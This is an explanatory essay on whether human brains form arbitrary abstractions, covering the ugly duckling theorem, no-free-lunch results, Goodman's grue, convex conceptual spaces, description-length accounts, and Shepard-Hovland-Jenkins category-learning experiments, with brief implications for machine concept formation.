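# Whether the human brain forms arbitrary abstractions, and what that implies for machine concept formation

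## What it would mean for a brain to form an arbitrary abstraction

Categorisation is treating different things as the same for some purpose. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, call it fundamental to life, because an animal that can judge one thing to be like another can use its past to guide what it does now. Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists study how people form categories, and machine learning researchers now study how artificial neural networks do. They all ask how freely a learner can group things. There are just over a million possible selections from twenty household objects, and people use almost none of them. Perhaps the brain could form the others but never has reason to, or perhaps something about the way it learns makes it unlikely to form them.

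Someone who learns that the animal behind a gate is a dog can expect it to bark, have four legs and possibly bite. In *Ad hoc categories* (1983), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou used a version of another grouping, "things to save from a burning house", whose members include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These look nothing alike, but in a fire people would try to save them all. A third grouping could be made by writing the names of twenty objects on slips of paper and drawing five from a hat, such as a kettle, a candle, a stamp, a left shoe and the dog. From the fact that the candle is on this list, you can't infer anything else about it.

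### The basic terms

A category is a set of things that someone treats as equivalent for some purpose. A concept is the mental or machine state that picks out a category and supports inferences about its members. Dogs, for example, are the members of a category that a person picks out using the concept of a dog in their head. Two different concepts can pick out the same thing. In *Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea mentions Babylonian astronomers who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and did not realise that both picked out Venus.

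Shea requires more of a concept than this definition does. He thinks a concept must be usable in deliberate thought and combine freely with other concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but a listener can do that without having a concept of /r/ to use in thought. A brain can therefore sort things reliably without having a concept in Shea's sense, which is a reason to be careful about what we conclude from sorting experiments.

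A representation is the pattern of activity, in neurons or network units, by which a system encodes an item. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two conditions for such a pattern to count as a concept in a trained network. Part of the network must become active when the input is an instance of the concept, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The second condition is harder to meet, because activity that occurs when the input is a dog, for example, could be a by-product of something else. It seems fair to apply the same conditions to brain recordings.

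An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about particular cases, drops the rest, and extends to new cases. Yee (2019), in *Abstraction and concepts*, gives the example of a leaf stuck to a dog's coat. Over many encounters with dogs, recurring properties come to count for more in the concept and the leaf drops out. The concept "animal" drops still more, including size and shape. Barrett and Miller describe the same process as lossy compression. The brain reduces signals with many dimensions to a summary with fewer, and all the signals that share a summary form a category. Suppose ten measurements describe each household object, and a learner keeps only weight and price. Any two objects of equal weight and price would then be interchangeable to the learner. Keeping colour and age instead would produce different categories, so the categories depend on what determines which dimensions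 are kept.

*Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* lists six senses of "abstraction" that Barsalou distinguished. One is the opposite of concreteness, by which "truth" is abstract and "dog" is not. "Dog" is still an abstraction in the sense of a summary that extends to new cases.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. A child who has heard "dog" applied to three spaniels could think the word means spaniels, all dogs, or spaniels and teapots. The examples fit each meaning equally well, so something else must determine which one the child chooses. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. Freiesleben applies it to the choice of a network's architecture and starting weights, such as connecting only neighbouring units in networks built for images.

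A heuristic is a procedure that ignores some information to decide or learn with less effort. In the textbook chapter *Concepts*, Levering and Kurtz imagine a listener who counts any song sung with a southern twang as country music and ignores everything else. Heuristics are one source of inductive bias, because a learner who never attends to rhythm cannot learn a category that depends on it.

### Association and abstraction

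An association is a link between a particular item and a label or a response. Someone who memorises the five objects from the hat has five associations, each linking one object to the label "on the list". These associations don't help them classify a new object, such as an umbrella, and there is no correct classification because the draw is over. Someone who has an abstraction can tell whether the umbrella belongs.

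Whether a learner stores cases or a summary does not determine whether it has formed an association or an abstraction. Levering and Kurtz describe the exemplar account of concepts, on which a person stores the individual apples they have met, with no summary, and recognises a new apple because it is close to the stored ones. Stored cases can be extended to new ones in this way if the learner also has a measure of similarity, which ignores some differences and keeps others. Only behaviour on new cases shows how far a learner's learning extends, whatever it has stored.

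A person who has memorised the list from the hat might pass that test without forming a new category. They might accept a second kettle because it resembles the first, which only extends "kettle", a category they had before the experiment began.

An abstraction must extend to new cases, which a randomly drawn list cannot do. It can still be arbitrary if its rule classifies new cases but is useful for nothing else. The rule "objects whose English name has an even number of letters" includes the kettle and the stereo, excludes the dog and the blanket, and also applies to new objects such as the umbrella, which it includes. But after classifying the umbrella, the learner can predict nothing more about it and has no reason to treat it like the kettle. A brain that grouped things by such rules, for no further reason, would be forming arbitrary abstractions.

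### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a category arbitrary may have any of several things in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the members share no structure in the world. Barsalou, following the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, notes that properties come in clusters. A thing with feathers, for example, is far more likely to fly and build nests than to have gills. Members of a structure-based category share correlated properties, so knowing some of them predicts others. A forum post, *What is Abstraction?*, makes the more general point that, for some systems, many questions require roughly the same information. In statistical mechanics, for instance, the large-scale starting conditions are enough to calculate any later large-scale measurement. The post treats this as a fact about the system, whoever is describing it.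 By this standard, the burning-house category is arbitrary, because the dog in it has much more in common with mammals outside the category than with the stereo.

Or they may mean that the members share no use. The burning-house category is not arbitrary in this sense because it is use-based, meaning that its members are alike in what people can do with them or need to do about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes its members as sharing the feature "invaluable". This is a shared property, but it depends on the owner and the occasion, and people can't infer from it what an object is made of or how it behaves. Use-based categories can also be lasting. The same entry counts "food" as one because it includes plants, animals and artefacts, and people use the category so regularly that it has its own word.

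Barrett and Miller would draw this line differently. In their view, the brain starts from abstract plans for action and uses them to organise incoming signals, so things are equivalent only in relation to the brain that groups them. Orenstein (2026) explains in *Rethinking how our brains use categories to make sense of the world* that, on this account, even "dog" arises from a person's needs and a set of learned actions, such as running away or petting. If that is right, every category is use-based to some degree. But running away from a dog is a good plan only because things that look like dogs tend to have teeth and to give chase. "Dog" can therefore have both structure and use, whichever comes first in the brain, while the list from the hat still has neither.

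In a third sense, a boundary is arbitrary when it is conventional, meaning that a community has settled on one of several equally good alternatives. English speakers could have drawn the line between blue and green a little nearer to green and communicated just as well. Shades of blue resemble one another wherever the line falls, so a boundary that differs between communities does not show that the category lacks structure.

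In the strict sense, a category is arbitrary if its members share neither predictive structure nor a common use, so nothing further can be inferred from membership. This sense combines the first two meanings and leaves out convention. It also excludes the looser idea, sometimes associated with the word, that concepts vary between uses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers now call all concepts "ad hoc", meaning that a concept never takes quite the same form twice. In Shea's example, someone thinking about hunting birds draws on different information from someone thinking about keeping birds as pets. This variation doesn't make the concept arbitrary in the strict sense, because each version may fit the world and the person's purpose well.

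### Learning, forming and reusing a category

"The brain can form arbitrary abstractions" might mean that it can learn them when taught, that it forms them without prompting, or that it keeps and reuses them in new inferences. These claims differ a lot in strength. For example, a person who learns the even-letter rule in a laboratory may never form a similar one without prompting.

One way to test whether the brain can form arbitrary abstractions is to teach people an arbitrary category by labeling examples and correcting mistakes. The claim would be supported if learners correctly classified new items, especially items for which the rule gives one answer and resemblance to the trained items gives another. Without such items, memory plus similarity could explain the success. It would count against the claim if learners mastered the trained items but stayed at chance on new ones after ample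 practice, even though they could perceive the relevant features and remember that many items. Slow learning would not refute the claim, because if an arbitrary category takes ten times as long to learn as a structured one of the same complexity, the brain has still learned it. The extra time roughly measures the brain's bias. Success with a hundred arbitrary categories would still leave open whether there are others the brain cannot learn.

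People form abstractions without prompting when nobody gives them labels. Levering and Kurtz point out that people learn their categories of music largely this way, from unlabelled songs. It would be strong evidence for arbitrary formation if people freely chose groupings with no structure or use about as often as structured or useful ones that are equally simple to state. They would also have to choose the same groupings again on another day, since careless sorting produces arbitrary groups too. A steady preference for structure or use would count against the claim. The groupings compared must be equally simple because, although the even-letter rule is short, most groupings without structure or use take longer to state, so a preference for short rules could be mistaken for a preference for structure.

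Goal-made categories, such as things to save from a burning house, do not support this claim. They show that people with a purpose can form groups that do not follow the world's clusters, not that people form groups for no purpose. It is also hard for an experimenter to be sure that a grouping has no purpose. One that looks pointless may have a use the experimenter has not thought of, or may come from a heuristic that works well in ordinary life but misfires on odd laboratory materials.

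**Keeping and reusing.** The learner has to use the category later, without a reminder, in an inference that was not part of the training. Under Shea's requirement of free combination, for example, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Reuse is awkward to test with an arbitrary category, which by definition supports no sound inferences. But a researcher could tell the learner a new fact about one member and see whether the learner expects it to be true of the others. That expectation would be unfounded, but it would still show that the learner was using the grouping as a concept. If the learner can apply the rule on request but never infers anything from it, or loses it soon after the task ends, that is evidence against reuse.

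A further difficulty is that using an arbitrary category can turn it into a use-based one. Twelve people picked by lot for a jury may have nothing in common that sets them apart from their neighbours. Once they are serving, they sit in the same room and have the same duty, and knowing that someone is a juror tells you a good deal about where they will be during the trial. So a researcher who finds people reusing a category that began as arbitrary needs to check that it was still arbitrary when they reused it.

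### Why the answer matters for machines

A machine can agree with people on every case it has seen and still have a different category. Freiesleben points out that a neural network often has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so infinitely many versions of it fit the examples perfectly and predict badly elsewhere. A learner that could form any grouping might settle on one of these, sort its training pictures just as a person would, and disagree with people on the next one. One of Freiesleben's examples is a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task was meant to teach. Whether to expect machines to avoid such groupings depends partly on why people do. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has low-dimensional summaries that a wide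 range of learners will come to use. If that is why, machines should tend to find them too. The convergent abstraction hypothesis is weaker. It holds that learners share abstractions when they share environments and pressures, and may diverge otherwise, so a machine with no body and no needs might group things quite differently. If the brain has no preference among groupings at all, people's concepts must agree because of teaching, and a machine would need the same teaching to form the same concepts.

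## Arguments from logic and learning theory

A brain with no preference among groupings could remember every lesson, but it could not extend any of them to a new case. People can, so they must bring some preference to whatever they are taught. The proofs are short enough to work through by hand and don't depend on any facts about neurons.

### Similarity without weights

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, a kettle has as much in common with a dog as with a teapot, so shared properties can't explain why the kettle and the teapot seem to belong together. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

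A predicate is a description that is true of some objects and false of the others, so each predicate can be treated as the set of objects it is true of. For a kettle, a teapot, a dog and a stamp, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, because each object is either in the set or out of it. This includes the predicate that is true of everything and the one that is true of nothing. The kettle and the teapot share four predicates, which correspond to the sets containing the two alone, with the dog, with the stamp, and with both. The kettle and the dog also share four, because the teapot and the stamp can each be in or out. Every pair shares exactly four predicates and differs on exactly eight, so neither count makes the kettle more similar to the teapot than to the dog. With n objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, so any two of twenty household objects share 262,144.

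Rejecting "kettle or dog" because it isn't a real property means giving it a weight of zero, which requires a reason. Suppose the predicate true of only the kettle and the teapot, "vessel for hot drinks", counts ten times as much as any other. The kettle and the teapot then score 13, and every other pair scores 4. If "kettle or dog" had the tenfold weight instead, the kettle and the dog would score 13 and be the most similar pair.

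Even a comparison limited to familiar properties needs weights. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end. Medin and other colleagues later added that a zebra would be more like a barber's pole than a horse if stripes counted for enough.

One way to set the weights is by simplicity. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats each predicate as a computer program that produces the set of its members, and gives a program of length L the weight e^(−βL). The number β controls how steeply the weights fall as programs get longer. When β is very large, the shortest programs have nearly all the weight, and two objects are similar if it takes little extra code to get from one to the other. When β equals the natural logarithm of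 2, each extra bit halves a program's weight. As β approaches zero, the weights even out and all pairs become equally similar again, so Watanabe's result is the extreme case in which simplicity has no effect. However, a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and Imafuku fixes one machine in advance.

### Prediction without a bias

A similar result holds for prediction. For example, a teacher sorts eight cards, one for each combination of large or small, red or blue, and round or square, into "in" and "out" and reveals six of the labels. The three red cards among the six are in and the three blue ones are out. One red card and one blue card remain. Of the 256 ways to sort eight cards, four agree with the six labels, since each remaining card could be in or out.

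Most people would guess that the red card is in and the blue card is out, but a perverse learner might guess the reverse. The table gives the number of correct guesses in each case.

| True labels of the remaining cards | Guess: red in, blue out | Guess: red out, blue in |
|---|---|---|
| Red in, blue in | 1 | 1 |
| Red in, blue out | 2 | 0 |
| Red out, blue in | 0 | 2 |
| Red out, blue out | 1 | 1 |
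| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible guesses also average one right out of two. A seventh label wouldn't help, because the remaining card could still have either label, and any guess about it would be right half the time. In 1994 Cullen Schaffer proved a general version of this, one of the "no free lunch" results. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the items, no method of learning from labelled examples beats coin-tossing on items it hasn't seen.

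That average treats all the labellings as equally likely, but we don't have to assume that they are. Suppose teachers who have sorted the first six cards by colour continue to do so 70% of the time, and each of the other three completions has a 10% chance. The ordinary guess then gets 80% of the remaining labels right, and the perverse one gets 20%. So the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that does well in the actual world. A learner does well when its inductive bias fits the categories it meets, and the same bias would make it do badly on categories that don't fit.

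The theorem also concerns only unseen items, so it sets no limit on how many associations a brain can learn. A brain that could memorise any of the 256 sortings, card by card, would be consistent with the theorem.

### Grue and the replies to it

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is thus also evidence for "all emeralds are grue", yet the two disagree about emeralds first examined after t. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. The emeralds examined so far correspond to the six cards, and green and grue are two ways of filling in the rest. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) brought grue and the ugly duckling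 under a single general theorem.

Whether "grue" or "green" has the simpler definition depends on the words a person starts with. Goodman made this point in answer to the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. He defined a companion word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and are blue, or are not examined before t and are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

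Goodman thought that people project "green" onto new cases because their past success in projecting it has entrenched the word in their language. That may be true of adults, but a child who has never projected anything has no past success to rely on. In a 1969 essay on natural kinds, W. V. Quine argued that the preference begins with an inborn standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without an inborn standard, Quine argued, every stimulus would be equally like every other, and the animal could never form a habit. He thought these standards fit the world because of natural selection, since animals that grouped things badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants.

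Natural selection does not justify expecting green emeralds, because ancestors who expected grue emeralds would have done exactly as well up to now, since t is still to come. It is more promising as an explanation of why brains group things as they do. An eye responds to the light that reaches it, but an animal that sorted by grue would also need to track which objects someone had examined before a certain date, which would have brought no advantage so far. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that survival is a poor guide to what the world is like, since poor reasoning can be adaptive, and they note how far our colour concepts are from the physical spectrum of light. Quine would have agreed about colour, but he thought that people had risen above their inborn standards by developing others for science.

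David Lewis looked for the difference between green and grue in the world instead. He counted any set of things, however arbitrary, as a property, but held that a small minority of properties are more natural than the rest. He needed this distinction partly for his account of laws of nature, on which the laws are the axioms of the best way of systematising everything that happens. If any vocabulary were allowed, someone could invent a predicate F that is true of exactly the things in a world like ours, and the single law "everything is F" would be the briefest system but would explain nothing. Lewis denied that facts about human psychology make some properties more natural than others. His view alone therefore gives no reason to expect a brain to prefer the natural ones. That expectation needs a further account, such as Quine's, of how brains come to be sensitive to them.

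Richard Boyd came closer to such an account by arguing that many kinds are clusters of properties that causes keep together. Dogs share descent and breed with one another, so an animal that barks usually also has four legs, fur and a good sense of smell. No single property is essential, and borderline cases are to be expected. On this account, a structure-based category can support predictions because the causes that produced the known properties usually produced the others too. A learner who noticed such clusters would therefore do better than one who grouped things at random. But causes don't always pick out a single best grouping. An ecologist and a geneticist can group the same organisms differently and both make good predictions. Scholz and Vosgerau report that Boyd himself came to accept more than one legitimate way of dividing up nature.

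Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar position from physics in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, a forum post he describes as speculative. The details of how a door's atoms are moving are lost before they can reach a person across the room. The person receives only information that many of the door's particles carry at once, such as what the door is made of and whether it is open. Ruthenis infers that any environment has only a few good high-level models, and that the choice among them is not completely arbitrary. He also accepts that the right model depends on what someone is doing. Someone looking at the door through an electron microscope needs different information, and a taxi driver on the way to the house doesn't need to know about the door at all. If this is right, people choose according to their purposes from a limited set of summaries that the world makes useful.

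### Convex regions

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to make the idea of a natural concept measurable. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities, and the closer two points are, the more similar the things. Colour has three such dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and hue forms a circle. He proposes that a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning that every point between any two points in the region is also in it. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, explains how the theory extends this from properties such as "green", which adjectives typically express, to concepts such as "apple", which nouns typically express. A concept is a bundle of convex regions in several domains, perhaps colour, shape and taste, together with the weight of each domain and information about how the regions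 go together.

Convexity is a strong bias. If eight lines differ only in length and are numbered from shortest to longest, there are 256 ways to choose which ones belong to a category. Only 36 of these are unbroken runs, leaving aside the empty group. If a learner is told that lines 3 and 6 are in the category and lines 1 and 8 are out, the other four can still be labeled in 16 ways. A learner who assumes convexity can infer that lines 4 and 5 are in, which leaves only four possibilities.

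The proposal also seems to exclude grue. With time added to the colour space, grue occupies the green region before t and the blue region after it. A point between a grue point before t and one after it can be green but later than t, and therefore not grue. So the grue region isn't convex, while the green region continues unbroken across t. Scholz and Vosgerau note that convexity is only a necessary condition, since "not black" is presumably a convex region too.

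But whether a region is convex depends on the space. Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, draws a colour circle whose sectors are grue, bleen and similar colours. Each sector keeps the same neighbours at all times, and in that space grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors had conceded in passing that such a space is easy to construct, but he ruled it out because a legitimate space must have natural quality dimensions. Täljedal replies that the choice of dimensions, not convexity, then excludes grue. If dimensions could be chosen freely, any category could be made convex. The five objects from the hat are scattered across any space of size, colour and shape, but they fit into one convex region of a space with the dimension "on the list".

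Gärdenfors has a fair answer, at least as a description of people. Psychologists map the colour space by asking people how alike various colours look and calculating the space that best fits the answers, rather than by choosing the dimensions themselves. In such a space, green would presumably form a single region, while grue would be split. But this makes the proposal depend on Quine's. The similarity judgements already contain the bias, and convexity is a further claim about what people do with those judgements. That claim might be true, and experiments can test it.

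Täljedal also argues that some perfectly good predicates are not convex. In a space with the force of a blow on one axis and "whole" or "broken" on the other, a fragile object is whole at low force and broken at high force. "Fragile" therefore occupies a region with a break in it, as grue does, yet people can safely predict that the next wine glass will be fragile. The example is weaker than it looks, because on a single dimension for the force needed to break a thing, fragile things form an unbroken range at the low end. But this reply depends on choosing a space to suit the predicate, which is exactly what Täljedal objects to. He also compares grue with "mortal", since both involve a change over time. The comparison works only because he takes a grue emerald to be one that is green before the date and blue afterwards, whereas in Goodman's version the emerald does not change.

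Categories based on use are harder for the theory to explain, as Gärdenfors admits. A pen, for example, can have almost any colour and many shapes. He has suggested representing such objects by the actions they make possible, which would group them together in a space of actions. Scholz and Vosgerau mainly object that orcs and wizards would probably pass the convexity test as well as tigers do, so convexity can't be what makes a category natural. They think it measures how economical a concept is for a mind to use. This objection does little to weaken the theory as an account of how brains group things, since a brain might well prefer economical concepts whether or not they correspond to anything in the world.

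### A mind that can combine anything

The bias is easy to see when concepts are described geometrically, but the mind looks much freer when they are described as formulas. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks by what each supports without additions. It finds that geometric frameworks handle similarity well but make concepts hard to combine, while symbolic ones make combination easy but generalise poorly. Someone who thinks of concepts as formulas will therefore tend to notice how many concepts a mind could build.

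Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in a language of thought, in which a limited stock of basic concepts combines by rules into an unlimited number of complex ones. A mind with the concepts "large", "red" and "round", along with "and", "or" and "not", can completely describe any one of the eight cards described earlier, for example as "large and red and not round". It can then describe any of the 256 possible groups of cards, including ones that no one would ever want, by joining the descriptions of the group's members with "or".

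The logical operation NAND, which is true unless both its inputs are true, can define all other logical operations. "Not A" is the same as "A NAND A", "A and B" is "not (A NAND B)", and "A or B" is "(not A) NAND (not B)". Logicians call a set of operations that can define all the others functionally complete. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a post that carries a warning that much of it is probably wrong, Ruthenis bases an account of general intelligence on this fact. On this account, a mind can only define new concepts in terms of ones it already has, so it must start with some primitives. If those are functionally complete, the mind can combine them to define any mathematical object, and so can model any environment. With unlimited working memory, it hardly matters which functionally complete set it starts with.

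The argument is sound for a finite collection of things that a learner can tell apart. If the brain has primitives like these, it can represent any grouping of twenty household objects. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. If a learner can't tell two cards apart, no formula will put one in a category and leave the other out. There are also more sets of whole numbers than finite formulas, so most sets of whole numbers have no description in any language.

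### What a mind can express and what it will reach

A learner may be able to express a category without ever arriving at it. In the survey *Towards a universal language of concepts*, Parab (2026) argues that programs are a good universal format for concepts because programmers can take them apart, recombine them and give long ones short names. Parab then asks whether a format is enough, since learning a concept means finding the right program among all the possible ones. Researchers in this tradition usually assume that learners favour shorter programs. They measure a category by its description length, the length of its shortest expression in a given language. Psychologists have used versions of this measure to predict how hard people find a category.

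Any language has few short descriptions. A list of twenty ones and zeros can specify any of the million or so groupings of twenty objects, but there are only 1,023 strings of ones and zeros with fewer than ten digits. So in any binary language, fewer than one grouping in a thousand has a description less than half as long as the list. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore ignore nearly all groupings, even though it could express every one of them.

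Search widens the gap. A learner that tried every binary string in order of length would need about two million attempts to cover the strings of up to 20 digits and about two trillion to cover those of up to 40. At a thousand attempts a second, the longer search would take about seventy years. Real learners presumably use examples to guide their search, and they can skip it if somebody tells them the rule.

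Ruthenis acknowledges that for any fixed set of primitives, some patterns will take millions of them to describe. As a remedy, Ruthenis proposes chunking, in which the mind replaces a long construction with a single new concept that keeps only what matters from outside. "Cousin" is a short word for "child of a sibling of a parent", and once people have it they can build "second cousin" without starting again. Each chunk changes which categories have short descriptions, so the mind can form groupings that were previously too long to describe. But it has to find each new chunk using the concepts it already has, and Ruthenis concedes that with badly chosen primitives it might never find the simple and useful ones. The starting set therefore matters a good deal to a mind with limited memory.

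Which categories have short descriptions also depends on the language. In a language with "green" and "blue" as primitives, "green" takes one word and "grue" takes a sentence, while the reverse is true in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as primitives. If both languages can express any program, a fixed translator can convert descriptions in one into descriptions in the other, so the two lengths never differ by more than the length of a translator. That difference is small relative to very long descriptions, but everyday concepts may well be short enough for it to matter. If the translator takes 100 bits, and each bit halves the weight that a learner gives to a category, two learners could still disagree about a category's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

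This dependence helps researchers choose between languages that can express exactly the same categories. Logic alone cannot decide between such languages, but they lead to different predictions about which categories people will learn first. In 2016, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman used these predictions to compare sets of logical primitives, and found that a rich set described people's learning better than a minimal one such as NAND.

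A bias can be partly learned. Parab cites evidence that children who learn that dogs bark come to expect animals of the same kind to make the same sound, which helps them with the next animal they meet. But the sounds they had heard were equally consistent with a rule that holds only for pets, or only for animals met before a certain date, so they must already have preferred the broader rule. Any learner that generalises must have some preference before its first generalisation. It could be a preference for things that look alike, short formulas, clusters that share a cause, or whatever is useful. A brain that favoured grue over green would be equally consistent with every theorem here, so finding out which preferences people have requires observing what they learn.

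## Laboratory experiments in which people learn invented categories

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins measured how hard it is for people to learn different groupings of the same few items. A participant saw one item at a time, guessed whether it belonged to category A or category B, and then learned the right answer. The experimenters had invented the categories, so no participant knew them beforehand. Since every grouping used the same items, any difference in difficulty had to come from how the groupings divided them. Psychologists still use the design, and neuroscientists now have people learn some of the same categories in brain scanners.

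### Six ways to divide eight items

Each item is a square or a triangle, black or white, and large or small, which makes eight items. There are 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, but many of these differ only in which features they use. Putting all the black items in A, for example, has the same structure as putting all the large ones there. Ignoring such differences leaves six types, which Shepard and his colleagues numbered I to VI. The table gives one example each of Types I, II and VI.

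| Item | Type I | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | A | A | B |
| Small black square | A | A | A |
| Large white square | A | B | A |
| Small white square | A | B | B |
| Large black triangle | B | B | A |
| Small black triangle | B | B | B |
| Large white triangle | B | A | B |
| Small white triangle | B | A | A |

In Type I, shape alone determines the category. In Type II, shape and colour determine it together, and category A contains the black squares and white triangles. Neither feature helps by itself, because half of the squares and half of the black items are in A. Type VI depends on all three features. Knowing only that an item is a black square doesn't help, because one black square is in A and the other is in B. Changing any one feature of an item moves it to the other category, so the items most similar to it are all in that other category.

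Types III, IV and V lie in between. In each, one feature gives the right answer for six of the eight items, and the other two are exceptions. In one version of Type V, squares go in A and triangles in B, except that the small white square and the small white triangle swap places. With so few items, a random split usually follows a partial rule by chance. Choosing four items at random for one category would produce Type III or Type V about two times in three, and Type VI only once in 35.

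### Memorising and generalising

Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the experiment with 120 students at Indiana University, each of whom learned two of the types. Each student continued until they had gone 32 trials without an error or had completed 400 trials. Type I took 44 trials on average and Type II took 85. Types III, IV and V took between 120 and 135, and the differences among them were too small to be reliable. Type VI took nearly 200. The order was the same as in 1961.

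Although Type VI took so long, 36 of the 40 students eventually reached the target. In the first 16 trials students were wrong half the time, the rate expected from guessing, but after about 240 trials the average error rate had fallen to one in ten. *Cobweb* (2024), which presents a computer model of category learning, calls Type VI arbitrary because the members of each category share no common structure, yet nearly all the Indiana students learned it. Participants did less well in a shorter online version described in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, where about 45% mastered Type VI and all mastered Type I.

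It is less clear what these people had learned. The experimenters showed them only eight items, which are few enough to memorise. Someone who had memorised eight separate answers would score perfectly but would have only associations. Type VI does have a rule, which is that an item is in A if an odd number of the words "triangle", "white" and "small" apply to it. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* is therefore not quite right to treat memorising every item as the only way to solve Type VI. But a learner who never thinks of counting has to memorise, and perfect scores on the eight items can't distinguish that learner from one who uses the rule.

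Better evidence of abstraction comes from an experiment that the psychologists Shanks and Darby published in 1998. Participants learned which foods gave an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. Some foods caused a reaction when eaten separately but not together, while others caused one together but not separately. Shanks and Darby then asked about a new pair of foods, each of which had caused a reaction by itself. Someone judging by resemblance to the earlier cases would expect the pair to cause a reaction too, but someone following the rule that a pair has the opposite effect of its separate foods would not. The people who had learned the training cases best tended to follow the rule, while those who had learned them less well tended to go by resemblance.

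So some adults can learn a rule that doesn't group items by resemblance and extend it to new cases, even when the rule is no use to them outside the laboratory. This supports the claim that the brain can form arbitrary abstractions with teaching. However, the rule has a Type II structure, and people may not be able to learn and extend a rule with a Type VI structure.

### Difficulty and the length of a rule

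If learners memorised eight unrelated answers, all six types would be equally hard, so the way the items are grouped must affect how hard they are to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that the difficulty of a category is proportional to the length of the shortest formula for it. The formulas use only "and", "or" and "not", and a formula's length is the number of times features appear in it. He called the length of the shortest formula the category's Boolean complexity.

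Listing the four members of a category in full takes twelve mentions of a feature, three for each member. For Type I, the single word "square" replaces the list. Type II takes four mentions ("black and square, or white and triangular"). Type VI still takes ten, so a formula is barely shorter than the list. These counts apply the previous section's idea of description length to small categories, and they explain why memorising might be the best that most people can do with Type VI.

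Feldman tested the idea on 41 kinds of category, which had two to four members and three or four features. Participants looked at drawings of amoebas, with one species in the upper half of the screen and all other amoebas in the lower half. They studied them for ten to twenty seconds, depending on the size of the category, and then judged whether each amoeba belonged to the species. Accuracy fell as a category's formula got longer. Participants also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the finding an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept.

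For the original six types, Feldman gave the lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order. But he found his formulas by approximate methods, and two of them are too long. One version of Type III contains the large black square, the small black square, the large white square and the small black triangle. Feldman's formula for it mentions properties six times, but "large and square, or small and black" describes the same items with four mentions. In Type IV, an item belongs if it has at least two of three properties, such as being square, black and large. Feldman's formula for this type also has six mentions, but "square and either black or large, or else black and large" has five.

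| Type | Average errors in Nosofsky and colleagues' replication | Length given by Feldman | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| II | 3.2% | 4 | 4 |
| III | 6.1% | 6 | 4 |
| IV | 6.5% | 6 | 5 |
| V | 7.5% | 6 | 6 |
| VI | 14.3% | 10 | 10 |

With the shorter formulas, Types II and III should be equally hard, but the students made about twice as many errors on Type III. Formula length is still a good rough guide to difficulty, since the same types still rank as easiest and hardest.

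The lengths also depend on which operations the language contains. If it had a single word for "exactly one of the two", chaining that word would describe Type VI with only three mentions, fewer than Type III or Type IV would need. A learner who thought in such a language would presumably find Type VI fairly easy. People find it hard, which suggests that they can't readily chain this operation. The order of difficulty is therefore evidence about which bias people bring to the task, a question the theorems left open.

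### When the order changes

Type II's place in the order of difficulty is the least stable part of the result. A learner who went by overall resemblance should find it harder than Types III, IV and V, because it puts black squares and white triangles in the same category, though they have little in common. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people avoid this difficulty by ignoring size and attending only to shape and colour. Learners can't ignore any feature in Types III to V, because all three matter.

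In 2013 Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and reported a series of new experiments. They found that Type II was no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged people to form rules or attend to particular features. The online replication had roughly similar results. Its participants learned Types II and IV at similar rates, although more of them eventually mastered Type II (73% against 56%).

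Some learners find Type II harder than the types with exceptions. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014) collected these cases in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*. When the items are patches of colour that differ in brightness, saturation and hue, dimensions that people can't easily attend to one at a time, the order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II was also the hardest for children aged three, five and eight, who learned only the first four types.

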